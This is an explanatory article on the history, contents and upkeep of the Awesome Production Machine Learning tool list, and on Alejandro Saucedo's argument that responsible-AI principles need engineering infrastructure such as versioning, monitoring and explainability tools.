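# Alejandro Saucedo's Awesome Production Machine Learning list

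## Why Saucedo started a list of production tools, 2018 to 2020

Awesome Production Machine Learning is a list of open-source software on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. It covers tools for putting machine learning models into live use and keeping them working, such as software that deploys a model, tracks its errors, records which version is running, explains its outputs or defends it against attack. Programmers call a page like this, where maintainers choose links on one subject, an awesome list. Outsiders can suggest links by sending a proposed change, called a pull request. In 2026 the list held 545 libraries in 24 categories and had about 20,800 stars, according to the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Awesome Production Machine Learning*. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark, so the figure measures attention and is weak evidence of use.

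Alejandro Saucedo is a software engineer and the Institute's chief scientist. A 2019 O'Reilly speaker profile, *Alejandro Saucedo*, lists Eigen Technologies, Bloomberg and Hack Partners as his earlier employers. Before the Institute, he led a machine learning department that automated regulatory compliance, where he worked with lawyers to turn their expertise into model inputs, according to *Case Study* by NumFOCUS, an organisation that supports open-source scientific software. He later joined the governing council of the Association for Computing Machinery, according to EuroPython's *Alejandro Saucedo*.

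For most of the list's history, the organisation behind it was the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, a British non-profit. NumFOCUS dates its founding to January 2018, but the Institute now gives 2017. Its 2026 publications use the name Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety. It announced "the new face" of the organisation in issue #399 of its weekly *The Machine Learning Engineer Newsletter*, dated August 2026 in the newsletter's archive. That issue's footer still had the old name. In an undated post on its "new phase", the organisation described a consolidation of its policy work, open-source work and practitioner network, with no change of direction.

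In neither place did the Institute give a reason for its new name, the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety. It probably chose the name because its interests had moved towards the most capable models. The mission on its home page now concerns "frontier AI", and its *Nine commitments for responsible AI* adds to the original eight principles a ninth, on whether a system pursues what people intended. In its *State of Production ML reports*, the Institute also asks readers to cite its 2024 and 2025 surveys under the new name, although it collected the responses before announcing the change.

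### Why a trained model is not a finished product

Unlike an ordinary program, a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Training produces a file of numbers. Before anyone can use it, engineers have to set up model serving, which means running the model so that other software can send it inputs and receive its outputs. After that, real-world conditions start to differ from those in the training data.

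A lender might use a model to predict who will repay a loan. If the lender starts advertising to students, the new applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data. Engineers call this data drift. If a recession begins, similar applicants may default more often because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, which is called concept drift. Neither change makes the software crash. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* contrasts traditional software, which fails with error messages, with machine learning systems, which "fail silently". The lender will also wait months to learn which borrowers defaulted, so somebody has to monitor the inputs in the meantime.

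The best-known account of the problem is a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems". Technical debt is the extra work that programmers' shortcuts create later. In the paper's much-copied diagram, the model code is a small black box among much larger boxes for configuration, data collection, data checking, serving, monitoring and other infrastructure. The box sizes are illustrative, but Sculley and colleagues suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that connects the parts.

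They also argued that data dependencies cause more problems than code dependencies. A compiler can trace which parts of a program rely on which others, but few tools did the same for data. If another team at the lender corrects an error in how it calculates applicants' income, the loan model can make worse predictions because it learned from the faulty figures. That team may not know the model exists.

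Models are also hard to reproduce. If a rejected applicant complains in September about a decision from March, the engineers need the model used in March. To rebuild it, they need the exact data, code, settings and library versions from that time, and the data may have changed since.

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of deploying models and then monitoring, updating and tracking them in use. The Batch's *Machine Learning in Production* counts correcting data, spotting both kinds of drift, auditing performance and managing computation as part of the work, and describes much of it as still manual. O'Reilly's *Machine learning requires a fundamentally different deployment approach* calls getting systems into production the biggest issue facing machine learning, ahead of finding better algorithms.

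### The repository and the reasons for it

The repository was created on 15 August 2018 as awesome-machine-learning-operations, according to *awesome-production-machine-learning*, its page on Ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source projects. When the Institute began its newsletter, The ML Engineer, late that year, the tools column in *Issue #1* was headed "MLOps = ML Operations", evidently because the abbreviation still needed explaining. The column featured four tools from the list, MLflow, Sacred, FGLab and StudioML, chosen mostly for reproducibility.

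The list had a small audience at first. In early 2019, The ML Engineer's *Issue #8* thanked readers for almost 200 stars and 500 newsletter subscribers. When the Institute joined LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, The ML Engineer reported that large sections of the list had contributed to the LF AI Landscape, the foundation's map of the field.

Saucedo's closest account of his motives is about the Institute, so his reason for starting the list has to be inferred from it. He told NumFOCUS that there was plenty of high-level talk about AI ethics at the time, but that nobody could really understand "what is the infrastructure required" or which processes were needed to prevent harm. He argued that people with good intentions can still do wrong if they do not know how to carry them out. On that view, a list of working tools is part of an ethics project, because an engineer who wants to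 explain a model's decisions or rebuild last year's model first has to know what software exists for the job.

### Eight principles for engineers

The Institute had already written down what it wanted engineers to do. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *The Responsible Machine Learning Principles* presents eight commitments as a practical framework for technologists who design, develop or maintain systems that learn from data. Each one begins "I commit to", in the wording that *The 8 machine learning principles* reproduces, so it is the individual who makes the pledge and not the employer. In order, they ask an engineer to do the following:

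1. Human augmentation: work out what a wrong prediction would do to people and, when reasonable, have a person review the system's outputs.
2. Bias evaluation: keep documenting and monitoring bias, both during development and once the model is live.
3. Explainability by justification: keep improving the tools and processes that make the system transparent, where reasonable.
4. Reproducible operations: build the infrastructure that lets a team repeat its own steps to a reasonable degree.
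5. Displacement strategy: record the information that a business will need to soften the effect on workers whose tasks the system automates.
6. Practical accuracy: choose measures of accuracy and cost that fit the application. Two medical tests can have the same accuracy score when one misses tumours and the other raises false alarms.
7. Trust by privacy: protect the data of everyone whom the system touches, directly or indirectly, and tell them how.
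8. Data risk awareness: attend to the security of the data and the model during development.

These eight are weak as rules because none sets a threshold and four contain the word "reasonable", so an auditor would struggle to find anyone in breach. They work better as a specification for tools, since six of them commit the engineer to building tools, processes or infrastructure, and a list of software can help with that.

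Within a few months, the newsletter *The ML Engineer* explicitly connected the list to the principles. Around the end of December 2018, it announced a new section of the list on explaining predictions, which it tied to principle 3. Issue #4 linked tools for versioning data and models to principle 4, and Issue #6 placed four privacy libraries under principle 7. Some of the matches were loose. Issue #8 assigned notebook software, in which data scientists mix code, text and charts, to principles 2, 3, 4 and 5, although notebooks have no obvious bearing on principle 5, which concerns workers who lose their jobs to automation. Saucedo also used the eight principles to structure a 2019 conference talk on the available tools.

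### The XAI toolbox

The Institute also wrote software, XAI, an "eXplainability toolbox for machine learning". NumFOCUS traces XAI back to the principles, which led to AI-RFX, a procurement framework with templates for companies that buy AI systems. The framework drew on a maturity model, a questionnaire about whether suppliers can, for example, version their models and monitor live metrics. XAI then implemented parts of the framework using common Python libraries such as pandas and NumPy.

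Its worked example is a set of loan applications. The data contains twice as many men as women, and the lender had approved a significantly lower share of the women's applications. Saucedo said that a model trained on this data learned to reject every woman because this gave it the highest accuracy. In his process, the team looks for imbalances and documents them after cleaning the data and before choosing the model's inputs. It can then resample the data so that an under-represented group counts for more, look for inputs that give away gender, such as names, and build balanced sets for training and testing. Next, the team chooses its main metric based on whether a false positive does more damage than a false negative. Finally, the model might decide only the applications on which it is at least 80% confident, and people would handle the rest.

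Principles 2, 6 and 1 appear here as steps a programmer could carry out in an afternoon. But people still have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether the lender was right to reject the women it rejected. Resampling changes only how many women are in the data. The confidence threshold would not catch the problem on its own, since a model that has learned to reject women may do so with high confidence. Saucedo seems to have recognised these limits. He told NumFOCUS that removing all bias is impossible and that the aim is to identify the undesirable kinds. The Institute also proposed that subject experts, as well as data scientists, take part in data analysis, model evaluation and production monitoring. The case study, which NumFOCUS published to promote the libraries XAI relies on, gives no figures on how many teams used the toolbox.

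### What the early list contained

A GitHub user called eric-erki copied the list at an early stage, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-production-machine-learning* page preserves the contents of that copy. The copy is undated but was probably made between late 2019 and the summer of 2020. It includes Polynote, a notebook tool that Netflix released in October 2019, but has no section on anomaly detection. The list had that section by September 2020, when Paul van der Laken's blog reproduced its 22 section headings in *Repository of Production Machine Learning*.

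Context Awesome's *awesome production machine learning* counts 232 entries in 20 categories. The category totals on Ecosyste.ms add up to 234. Both figures are automatic and too high, because several entries occur more than once: a resource called Robust ML appears four times and a platform called MissingLink three times. Without the repeats about 224 remain. The largest categories, and the one for privacy, were these:

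| Category in the early copy | Entries as counted | Without repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining black-box models and datasets | 33 | 33 |
| Commercial platforms | 25 | 22 |
| Model and data versioning | 20 | 20 |
| Model deployment and orchestration | 19 | 18 |
| Language processing | 18 | 18 |
| Adversarial robustness | 17 | 14 |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | 7 | 7 |

The top category held explainability tools, which estimate which inputs led a model to a given output. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. At least seven of the 33 entries were tools for measuring or reducing unfair treatment of groups, and the Institute's own XAI was also included. This category and the ones for versioning, robustness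 and privacy made up about a third of the list, and each corresponded fairly directly to one of the principles. Much of the rest was for general engineering, such as data pipelines, storage, charts and labelling.

Saucedo seems to have started the list to help with operations, especially reproducibility, rather than to make models explainable. The original name and the first featured tools both point to operations, and the explainability section appeared about four months after the repository. Explainability then rose to first place in under two years. This must be partly because researchers were releasing so much explainability code alongside their papers, which makes up many of the section's 33 entries. The category for feature stores (shared databases of model inputs) had only two entries. The list includes commercial platforms despite its open-source label, which suggests that it was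 also meant to help teams decide what to adopt or buy.

The list's one-line description covered tools to "deploy, monitor, version and scale" machine learning, but the list had no category for monitoring. Alibi Detect, a library for detecting drift, was under adversarial robustness, and MLWatcher, which records a live classifier's metrics, was under versioning. By September 2020 the list had a section called "Model Serving and Monitoring".

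## How the list grew and who maintains it, 2020 to 2026

The list had almost 200 stars in early 2019. Ecosyste.ms recorded 16,443 in May 2024 and 19,078 on 1 September 2025. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, showed 20,367 by May 2026. The repository gained an average of about 240 stars a month from its creation to May 2024, about 170 from then to September 2025, and about 155 after that. The Institute's later figure of about 20,800 is consistent with the most recent rate.

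Interest has therefore declined but not disappeared. The monthly gain in stars is a better measure of current interest than the total, because few people withdraw a star and the total would keep rising even with few new readers.

Watchers are a better sign of continuing interest than stars. People who watch a GitHub repository get notices of its activity, and the maintainers suggest watching this one to receive monthly summaries of new tools. In September 2025 it had 424 watchers, about one for every 45 stars, so most people who bookmarked the list were not following it on GitHub. Some may have followed it through the newsletter, which had over 10,000 readers in early 2025 and over 70,000 that September, according to the list's front page. A sevenfold rise within months is unlikely, so the Institute probably updated an old figure or began counting differently.

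### What the maintainers added and removed

The early copy held about 224 different entries. The September 2025 version, which Ecosyste.ms preserves in full, has 464 entries in 23 categories. In 2026, the Institute's page has 545 in 24, and Context Awesome counts 543 from a slightly different copy. The maintainers have renamed and merged categories, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Category | Early copy | September 2025 | 2026 |
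| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability and fairness | 33 | 14 | 14 |
| Privacy, robustness and safety | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Versioning and experiment management | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Language processing | 18 | 38 | 45 |
| Deployment and serving | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Evaluation and monitoring | no category | 60 | 68 |
| Commercial platforms | 22 | no category | no category |
| Whole list | about 224 | 464 | 545 |

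The categories in the first three rows, which are the closest to the Institute's principles, together make up about 8% of the list, down from about a third. Evaluation and monitoring also relates to the principles about bias and practical accuracy, and including it would raise the current share to about a fifth.

Explainability fell furthest, from first place to 14 entries. The section kept SHAP, but the Institute's own XAI toolbox had gone by September 2025. Much of the early section was research code, and the maintainers now ask for actively maintained tools, so they probably removed entries that didn't qualify. They cut other categories just as hard. Ecosyste.ms also holds a copy of the list from about January 2025, with 24 tools for labelling and generating data. Half of those had gone by September, as had all but two of the copy's 11 tools for adversarial robustness, which attack models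 or defend them. Removing unmaintained tools doesn't explain why explainability has had no net growth since then, while the list as a whole gained 81 entries.

Evaluation and monitoring is now the largest category, but most of its entries are for evaluation. In September 2025, only about ten of its 60 entries had descriptions that mentioned monitoring a live application, and most of those were for applications built on language models. Many of the others test a model before release. For example, HumanEval runs model-written Python code to check whether it works, and GAOKAO-Bench tests models on questions from China's university entrance exam. Another benchmark in the category is based on a cooking video game.

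NannyML is probably the most useful entry for the lender in the earlier example. It estimates a deployed model's accuracy before the true outcomes are known and links drift alerts to changes in performance. Alibi Detect is listed under anomaly detection, so an engineer who looked only under monitoring would miss it.

Tools for language models have spread through most of the list. The deployment and serving category gained 18 entries between September 2025 and the 2026 version and lost none, and at least a dozen of the new ones are for language models. GPTCache, which stores a model's earlier answers for reuse, is under data storage, and AutoGPTQ, which compresses language models, is under model storage. The list has no category for LLMOps, the practice of running systems built on large language models, but its other categories cover much of it.

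The list still had a commercial platforms section in September 2020, but the section was gone by about January 2025. Removing it made the list fit its open-source label better, although the label is still applied loosely. For example, the entry for LangWatch, a monitoring platform, describes its licence as "fair-code", a term for licences that publish the code but restrict commercial use.

### A separate list for agents

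An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as calling other programs. The list's section on building agents had ten tools in the January 2025 copy and 17 in a version from a few months later on Ecosyste.ms. By September the section had been removed. SourcePulse's outdated summary of the list still mentions "Agentic Frameworks".

The Institute had moved the section to a new list. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-production-genai* shows that soon after the new list began in mid-2025, it had 43 tools in six categories, including all 17 from the old section. A later version, EthicalML's *Awesome Production Generative Artificial Intelligence*, added sections on monitoring agents and on security. The Institute then narrowed the list to agentic systems and renamed it. The Institute for Ethical Machine Learning's *Awesome Production Agentic Systems* has 79 tools in seven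 categories, including 36 frameworks for building agents, ten security tools and five tools for observing what agents do.

Few people seem to have found the new list. It had 17 stars in its first months and 133 in 2026, according to Context Awesome's *awesome-production-genai*. The 2026 figure is less than 1% of the main list's total. Somebody who consults only the main list will miss most of the agent tools. DeepTeam, promptfoo and Latitude are on both lists.

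### How a tool gets in

According to a 2024 copy of the contribution rules for Awesome Production Machine Learning, a project should be actively maintained and ideally at least six months old with 100 or more GitHub stars. Contributors must list it in alphabetical order and in only one section. To propose a new section, they must open an issue on GitHub for discussion and name at least five to ten tools that would belong there.

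The maintainers handle proposals under a principle they call "disagree and commit". They give feedback and make a decision, which they admit may not be perfect. If the discussion continues beyond a few exchanges, they reject and close the proposal because, they say, a three-line change can otherwise start a discussion ten times as long.

These rules take little effort to apply, which matters for volunteers with hundreds of entries to look after. But they favor projects that are popular and have survived, and they do not require anyone to install a tool, compare it with its rivals or check its security. Using stars as a test is also circular, because being on a popular list can bring a project more stars.

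By September 2025 the maintainers had accepted 284 of 336 pull requests, or 85%. Over the previous year they had accepted 70 of 79 and taken about a day on average to close each one. Those 79 pull requests drew two or three comments in total. Many probably came from regular contributors who already knew the rules, but so little discussion leaves few chances to catch mistakes.

Some mistakes have lasted. The descriptions of two evaluation tools, Prometheus-Eval and RagaAI Catalyst, were swapped in September 2025 and still were in 2026. DataHub and Melting Pot each appear twice, against the rules. On the Institute's page, the headings for model training and model storage are also swapped, so a reader who opens "Model Storage Optimisation" finds 27 training tools. Context Awesome now offers a connector that lets AI agents search the list, and they might miss a mix-up that a person would soon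 notice by following a link.

The descriptions are also uneven. Hamilton, a pipeline tool, gets more than 80 words, including a promise of "software engineering best practices without you knowing it", while the full entry for ROLL is "ROLL is a reinforcement learning library."

A script publishes the monthly summaries as releases, and there were 35 of these by September 2025. Readers can also use a search page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

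### Who does the work

By September 2025, the GitHub account zhimin-z had opened 218 of the list's 336 pull requests. The next most active contributor had opened 16, and Saucedo 11. 74 people had proposed changes, most of them only once or twice.

The account belongs to Zhimin Zhao of Queen's University in Canada, according to his conference profile. On his website, Zhao describes himself as a PhD candidate who studies MLOps and LLMOps. He hosts the search page, and in a Hugging Face post he introduced the list as "our latest project". His papers include a study of leaderboards that rank AI models, and his GitHub profile, zhimin-z, features a list of such leaderboards next to Saucedo's list. His interests may be one reason evaluation became the largest category.

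Pull requests are an incomplete record, however, because maintainers can also change the list directly. Zhao had made 19 of the first 26 changes to the generative AI list without opening a pull request, and Saucedo had made the other seven. Saucedo may likewise have done far more on the main list than his 11 pull requests show.

He also helped shape the list's categories. Ecosyste.ms' *EthicalML/awesome-production-machine-learning issues and pull requests* shows that he opened issues around 2020 proposing sections on model serving and outlier detection. A contributor called visenger then wrote the section on outliers.

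The main list's citation file, which tells researchers how to credit it, names only Saucedo, although Zhao proposed most of the recorded changes and appears to have done much of the recent upkeep. The newer list's file names both men. It is still fair to call the main list Saucedo's, since he started it and his Institute owns it.

This reliance on one volunteer is a risk, though the list was active in 2026. SourcePulse recorded 19 pull requests in 30 days, about three times the monthly average for the year to September 2025.

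### Saucedo's own tools

Saucedo was an engineering director at Seldon, a company that sells software for running models. Seldon developed four of the tools on the September 2025 list: Seldon Core and MLServer, which serve models; Alibi, which explains them; and Alibi Detect. Saucedo also created Kompute, a library for running calculations on graphics chips. The contribution rules do not mention tools that a maintainer built or was paid to work on, and the entries do not disclose Saucedo's connection to these tools.

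There is little sign that this distorted the list. The five tools make up about 1% of the entries, and all meet the 100-star guideline. Entries are in alphabetical order, so the maintainers can't put a favourite first, and Seldon Core appears among competitors such as KServe, BentoML and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. The removal of XAI is also evidence against favouritism.

The newsletter gave the Institute for Ethical Machine Learning more room for favouritism, because its editors picked a few tools to feature. One issue presented Seldon Core alongside three rival serving tools. Readers therefore saw alternatives, but a sentence about Saucedo's employer would have helped them judge the choice. The same sentence would be easy to add to the list.

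### Other maps of the field

Chip Huyen, an engineer who writes about machine learning systems, surveyed 202 tools in June 2020 and extended the survey to 284 that December. She sorted them by stage of work and year of launch, then wrote about what the patterns suggested about the industry. Her survey therefore explains more than Saucedo's list does, but it describes a single year, and a team choosing a tool in 2026 needs to know which tools people still maintain.

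The contributor visenger keeps a list of MLOps references that had 13,376 stars in October 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-mlops*, and had last been changed by visenger in November 2024. It covers the economics, governance and staffing of machine learning as well as software, and it links to Saucedo's list, as uithub's *awesome mlops* shows. It is more useful for learning the practice than for finding a tool. A list of MLOps tools by the user kelvins is a closer rival to Saucedo's. It began in May 2020 and had 3,585 stars in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a little over a fifth as many as Saucedo's list had that month.

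## The argument that responsible AI depends on infrastructure, 2019 to 2026

Saucedo has spoken about production machine learning at conferences nearly every year since 2019. In these talks he developed the argument that ethical principles for AI have little effect unless engineers have the software to carry them out.

At first Saucedo mostly presented tools. His February talk at the free-software conference FOSDEM, *The state of machine learning operations in 2019* (2019), grouped tools for reproducibility, monitoring, compliance and orchestration (coordinating many jobs and models) under the Institute's eight principles. Later that year, in *The state of Machine Learning Operations in 2019* (2019), written for the Python conference EuroPython, he said he had found the tools while compiling the list, which still had its original name.

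Saucedo (2020) made the full argument in a EuroPython keynote, *Meditations on First Deployment*. His slides showed three layers: principles at the top, industry standards and regulation in the middle, and open-source software at the bottom. He linked to the list as part of the bottom layer. On another slide he wrote, "Principles are useless if the foundation is not in place".

His example was a team that automates loan approvals. According to the transcript in TIB AV-Portal's *Meditations on First Deployment*, the team copies a model from a programming website, trains it on 8,000 past applications and gets 99% accuracy on the first attempt. Once live, the model rejects nearly everyone, because the training data contained hardly any approvals. If the lender had turned down 7,920 of the 8,000 applicants, a model could score 99% by rejecting every application. Nobody on the team meant any harm.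 A simple count of approvals and rejections would have exposed the problem, so the example supports better procedure more than better software.

### The argument in 2023

Saucedo gave a more developed version at a German Python conference in 2023, by which time he was an engineering director at the fashion retailer Zalando. The transcript in PyCon DE's *The State of Production Machine Learning in 2023* (2023) has the following steps:

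1. A model's life begins when people start using it, and a bad system can do more damage than having no system.
2. Companies publish ethical principles, but principles only guide. A company can hold as many round tables as it likes without changing anything if its infrastructure cannot put the results into effect.
3. Principles therefore have to lead to standards and frameworks, and those to software. Much of this software is open source, and its developers have to design it for the purpose.
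4. A group of ethical people can still produce a harmful system. Saucedo blamed past scandals on missing points of contact and poor practice more than on malice.
5. Accountability therefore has to sit at several levels. Individuals answer for their own competence and choice of tools, teams for bringing in people who know the subject, and organisations for governance and consistent objectives.

Steps 2 and 3 are about software, while steps 4 and 5 are about how people work together. Saucedo presents them as one argument, but a better tool may not help if well-meaning people cause harm because nobody consulted the right expert.

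An audience member asked how software could enforce regulation. Saucedo replied that he meant only that software should let a company comply, for example by making a high-risk system reproducible, explainable and open to audit.

In that talk he showed a crowded chart of tools and asked how anyone could find their way through it, but he did not name the list. In February 2024 he repeated the argument in *The State of Production Machine Learning in 2024* (Saucedo, 2024), this time recommending the list as a starting point and asking the audience to give it a star.

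Saucedo then spent less of his talks on the argument. In *The State of GenAI & Machine Learning in 2025*, a talk he gave in Berlin in July 2025, he spent about one minute of 25 on building responsible AI principles into platforms (Saucedo, 2025). In his abstract for *MLOps 2025*, a talk in Dublin that October, he promised tools and lessons from practice but did not mention principles. In 2026 he named neither the list nor the principles, and governance came up only when someone asked about it.

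### A second list, for principles and laws

The Institute for Ethical AI keeps a companion list for the upper layers, *Awesome AI Regulation, Principles & Guidelines*, which Saucedo also linked to in 2020. It sorts laws and national strategies by geography, across fifteen economic areas, and other material by theme, such as industry standards, checklists and courses. Context Awesome counts 140 resources in *awesome-artificial-intelligence-regulation*, including the EU's AI Act, the Beijing AI Principles and Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing models for bias.

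The Institute's list needs the same caution as the production list. Its entry for the AI Act calls it the first regulation implemented on AI, yet the list includes China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Still, the Institute has kept its list going where others have stopped. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, stopped taking submissions to its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* in April 2024 because it could no longer maintain the inventory and its attempts at crowdsourcing had failed.

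One of the two lists is organised by country and theme and the other by engineering task, so a reader who finds a legal duty in the first has to work out which part of the second is relevant. The Institute's procurement framework fills some of this gap. Saucedo said in 2020 that people found it hard to agree on best practice but much easier on red flags. The slides list eight red flags, including a supplier that cannot withdraw a live model without serious disruption.

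### The architectural blueprint

Saucedo's other way of connecting duties to tools is a diagram of what any production system needs, whichever products a team buys. He calls it an architectural blueprint. It has seven parts:

| Part | What it holds or does |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Past examples from which the team builds a model |
| Experimentation | Notebooks and larger computing jobs in which the team prepares data, tries settings and compares models |
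| Artifact store | The saved models, with the files that they need to run |
| Deployment | The step that moves a saved model into live use, by hand or automatically |
| Inference data | The new data that passes through the live model |
| Monitoring | Measurements of speed, accuracy and drift, alerts, and explanations of single predictions |
| Metadata | A record of which models are live, how risky each one is, and how data and models relate |

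The parts form a loop because a team may later use inference data for training. This reuse is difficult because live data arrives without correct answers attached, and in a system of several models, the output of one may be the input of the next, in a different format. Saucedo's example of such a system was Facebook's search, where some components run in advance and others run while the user waits. Metadata runs across the whole diagram because somebody has to record how all of these connect.

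Once a team agrees on the parts, it can set requirements for each, such as an alert when accuracy falls below 80%, and then choose tools that meet them. The blueprint is therefore more durable than any list of products. Saucedo said in 2026 that he drew it in 2017, which would make it older than the list. If so, the blueprint included monitoring before the list had a category for it.

The diagram does not include the people who approve a model or hear complaints about it. Saucedo discusses them separately, when he talks about teams and organisations.

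### Explaining a refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a lender's model rejects a self-employed applicant in March. In September she asks why, and the law requires the lender to give a reason.

The engineers start with the metadata in MLflow, which records training runs and keeps a register of model versions, and find that version 14 was live in March. They also need the application exactly as the model received it. If the lender did not save that inference data at the time, the engineers cannot continue, because no tool can recover it.

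Next, they fetch version 14 from the artifact store and run the application again. The model estimates a 23% chance of default, and the lender's limit is 20%. To find out how the model came to behave this way, they also need its training data. DVC stores a fingerprint of each dataset alongside the code, so engineers can retrieve the matching version.

Alibi can then search for a counterfactual, a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. It finds that if the applicant had owed £6,000 on credit cards instead of £9,000, the estimate would have been 19% and the model would have approved her. Evidently then compares the applications from March with the training data. The self-employed made up 8% of the training data but 25% of applicants in March, so the model was trained on relatively few people like her.

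The lender now has a good account of what the model did, but people still have to decide how to act on it. Somebody must check whether she really owed £9,000. A higher income might also have reversed the decision, so somebody must choose which counterfactual to give her, and that choice affects what she does next. The lender must also decide whether it is fair to apply the 20% limit to a group the model has little data on, and who has the authority to overrule the model.

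The explanation might also be wrong. When an audience member asked about this in 2023, Saucedo said that explainability tools are often models themselves and can be biased or mistaken, so they need the same scrutiny as the models they explain. The lender can test the counterfactual by changing the debt to £6,000 and running the model again. A tool that divides responsibility among the inputs is harder to test, because there is usually no correct division to compare its answer with.

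### Security as a missing foundation

Saucedo uses security as an example of a foundation that many teams lack. He and his colleagues wrote a list of the top ten machine learning security risks, modelled on a well-known list for web applications. The Institute for Ethical AI's *Agentic & ML Security* lists the categories, including unrestricted access to models, tampering with saved models, weaknesses in outside code, and poor logging. It also covers risks specific to agents, such as hijacked goals and excessive permissions.

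Saucedo also chaired a machine learning security committee at the Linux Foundation. The committee meets monthly, according to LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI branch. In 2026 he said he had started it in 2017, but that date is probably a mistake, since his biography for a 2022 talk, *Security in production machine learning systems*, mentions only a different Linux Foundation committee. This likely mistake also makes his date for the blueprint less certain.

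Security is one of the better examples for his argument, because a promise to protect a model means little without access controls. In *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, Evans (2025) showed how teams could apply existing open-source security tools to machine learning, but identified gaps that those tools leave.

### Whether infrastructure is necessary or sufficient

Saucedo's claim that principles are useless without infrastructure is too strong if taken literally, and some of the counterexamples are his own. In 2024 he pointed out that many banks and hedge funds still use linear models, partly because they cannot explain more complex ones well enough. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a lender with a short one could explain a refusal from the weights and the application form, without Alibi. Saucedo also often tells audiences that many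 problems do not need machine learning. A lender that decides against using a model may be acting on its principles, which requires no infrastructure.

The claim is much stronger for a company with dozens of complex models that change every few weeks. Nobody there can remember which version made which decision, or notice by eye that the applicants have changed, so the company needs software to reproduce decisions and detect drift.

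How much scrutiny a model needs depends on the risk. In 2020 Saucedo contrasted a prototype with railway signalling, and in 2024 he suggested that teams could limit a risky system to a few users or have people review its outputs. This is sensible, but a company has to judge the risk first, and the team that wants to launch the model has a reason to call the risk low.

Infrastructure alone is not enough to make AI responsible. In "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles have had more success. He argued that AI developers lack common aims and a duty to put the people affected first, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Tools can supply some of these methods, and the records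 they produce can help hold a company accountable. But tools cannot give the lender's engineers a duty to the applicant that outweighs their duty to their employer.

Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill found a related problem in the 27 AI ethics toolkits they examined for "Seeing Like a Toolkit" (2023). The toolkits often urged users to involve the people affected, but mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and gave little help with power inside organisations. Saucedo avoids part of this criticism because he has said since 2020 that large ethical problems cannot fall on a single developer. But he says little in his talks about conflict, such as when an engineer thinks the loan model is unfair and a manager wants it live by Friday. His 2020 slides address this only with the phrase "escalation structure".

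Newer work supports both sides. In March 2025, LF AI & Data published a framework for responsible generative AI. Much like Saucedo, it recommends open-source tools, arguing that principles and frameworks alone cannot produce a trustworthy system. *Responsible Engineering*, a chapter in a Harvard Edge university textbook, says that access controls, records of where data came from and audit systems make responsible practices enforceable at scale. Another version of the chapter adds that some value conflicts require deliberation among the people concerned, and that governance helps determine whether principles last in practice.

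Saucedo's own keynote contains perhaps the best argument that infrastructure is not enough for responsible AI. In it, he sorted people by whether they want to do good and whether they know how to act effectively. Tools help well-meaning engineers who lack the means, but they are just as useful to a lender that wants to run an unfair model reliably. Saucedo recommended standards and regulation for people who have the means and bad intentions.

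### From MLOps to LLMOps

By 2026 Saucedo was dividing the field's history into three eras. According to the transcript in PyCon DE's *Production ML across 2015-2035*, the "genesis" began around 2015, when engineers recognised technical debt and companies such as Uber built the first complete platforms. The second era, "messy innovation", lasted from 2018 to 2022 and was a rush of competing MLOps tools that the pandemic accelerated. The list began in 2018, and the rush of tools helps to explain why people wanted one. The third era is LLMOps.

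Teams in this era often start with a model another company has trained, so more of their work goes into the application around it. They have to keep track of prompts, the tools an agent may call and the databases it searches. Saucedo's diagram of the new stack includes agent coordination, guardrails, gateways to outside models, monitoring, security and metadata.

This is a change from 2024, when he said large language models should make no difference to a company's development process, although it might need extending. In 2026 he did not expect the two sets of tools to start aligning until around 2033.

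The change also makes the blueprint less useful for accountability. If the lender used an outside company's language model, the lender would probably have no access to the training data, and the supplier might replace the model between March and September. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety now lists unpinned model versions as a failure under its reproducibility principle. It recommends fixing the versions of models, prompts and configuration, but this helps only while the supplier keeps the old version available.

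Saucedo ended his history with forecasts, and warned that he would probably get 90% of them wrong:

| Year | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 2027 | Most organisations have MLOps engineers and give their developers at least one personal agent. The variety of LLMOps tools peaks, and the median time to put a model into production falls below a month. Less probably, a single monitoring standard emerges. |
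| 2030 | Most organisations have a central machine learning platform, and about 90% monitor their models. Providers stop subsidising use, and the price per token (a small unit of text) peaks. Tools for "autonomous ops" appear. |
| 2033 | Tools for autonomous systems become standardised. Systems begin to repair themselves, trace the causes of failures and manage gradual releases. |
| 2035 | Self-repairing systems are ordinary products and the subject of the next bubble. Artificial general intelligence has still not arrived. |

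The forecasts for monitoring and time to production are the easiest to check, because the Institute's survey already covers both. The monitoring forecast looks optimistic. About half of the organisations in the 2025 survey had no monitoring, and Saucedo said in the same talk that the industry had still not solved the problem.

He was more definite about governance. Asked how it would develop, he gave the example of an AI inventory, an organisation's record of the models and AI uses it has in operation. He thought this so basic that no company should need to be told to keep one. The inventory is the same thing as the metadata part of the blueprint. Because a company cannot assess models it does not know it has, it needs an inventory before it can match scrutiny to risk.

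### AI that deploys itself

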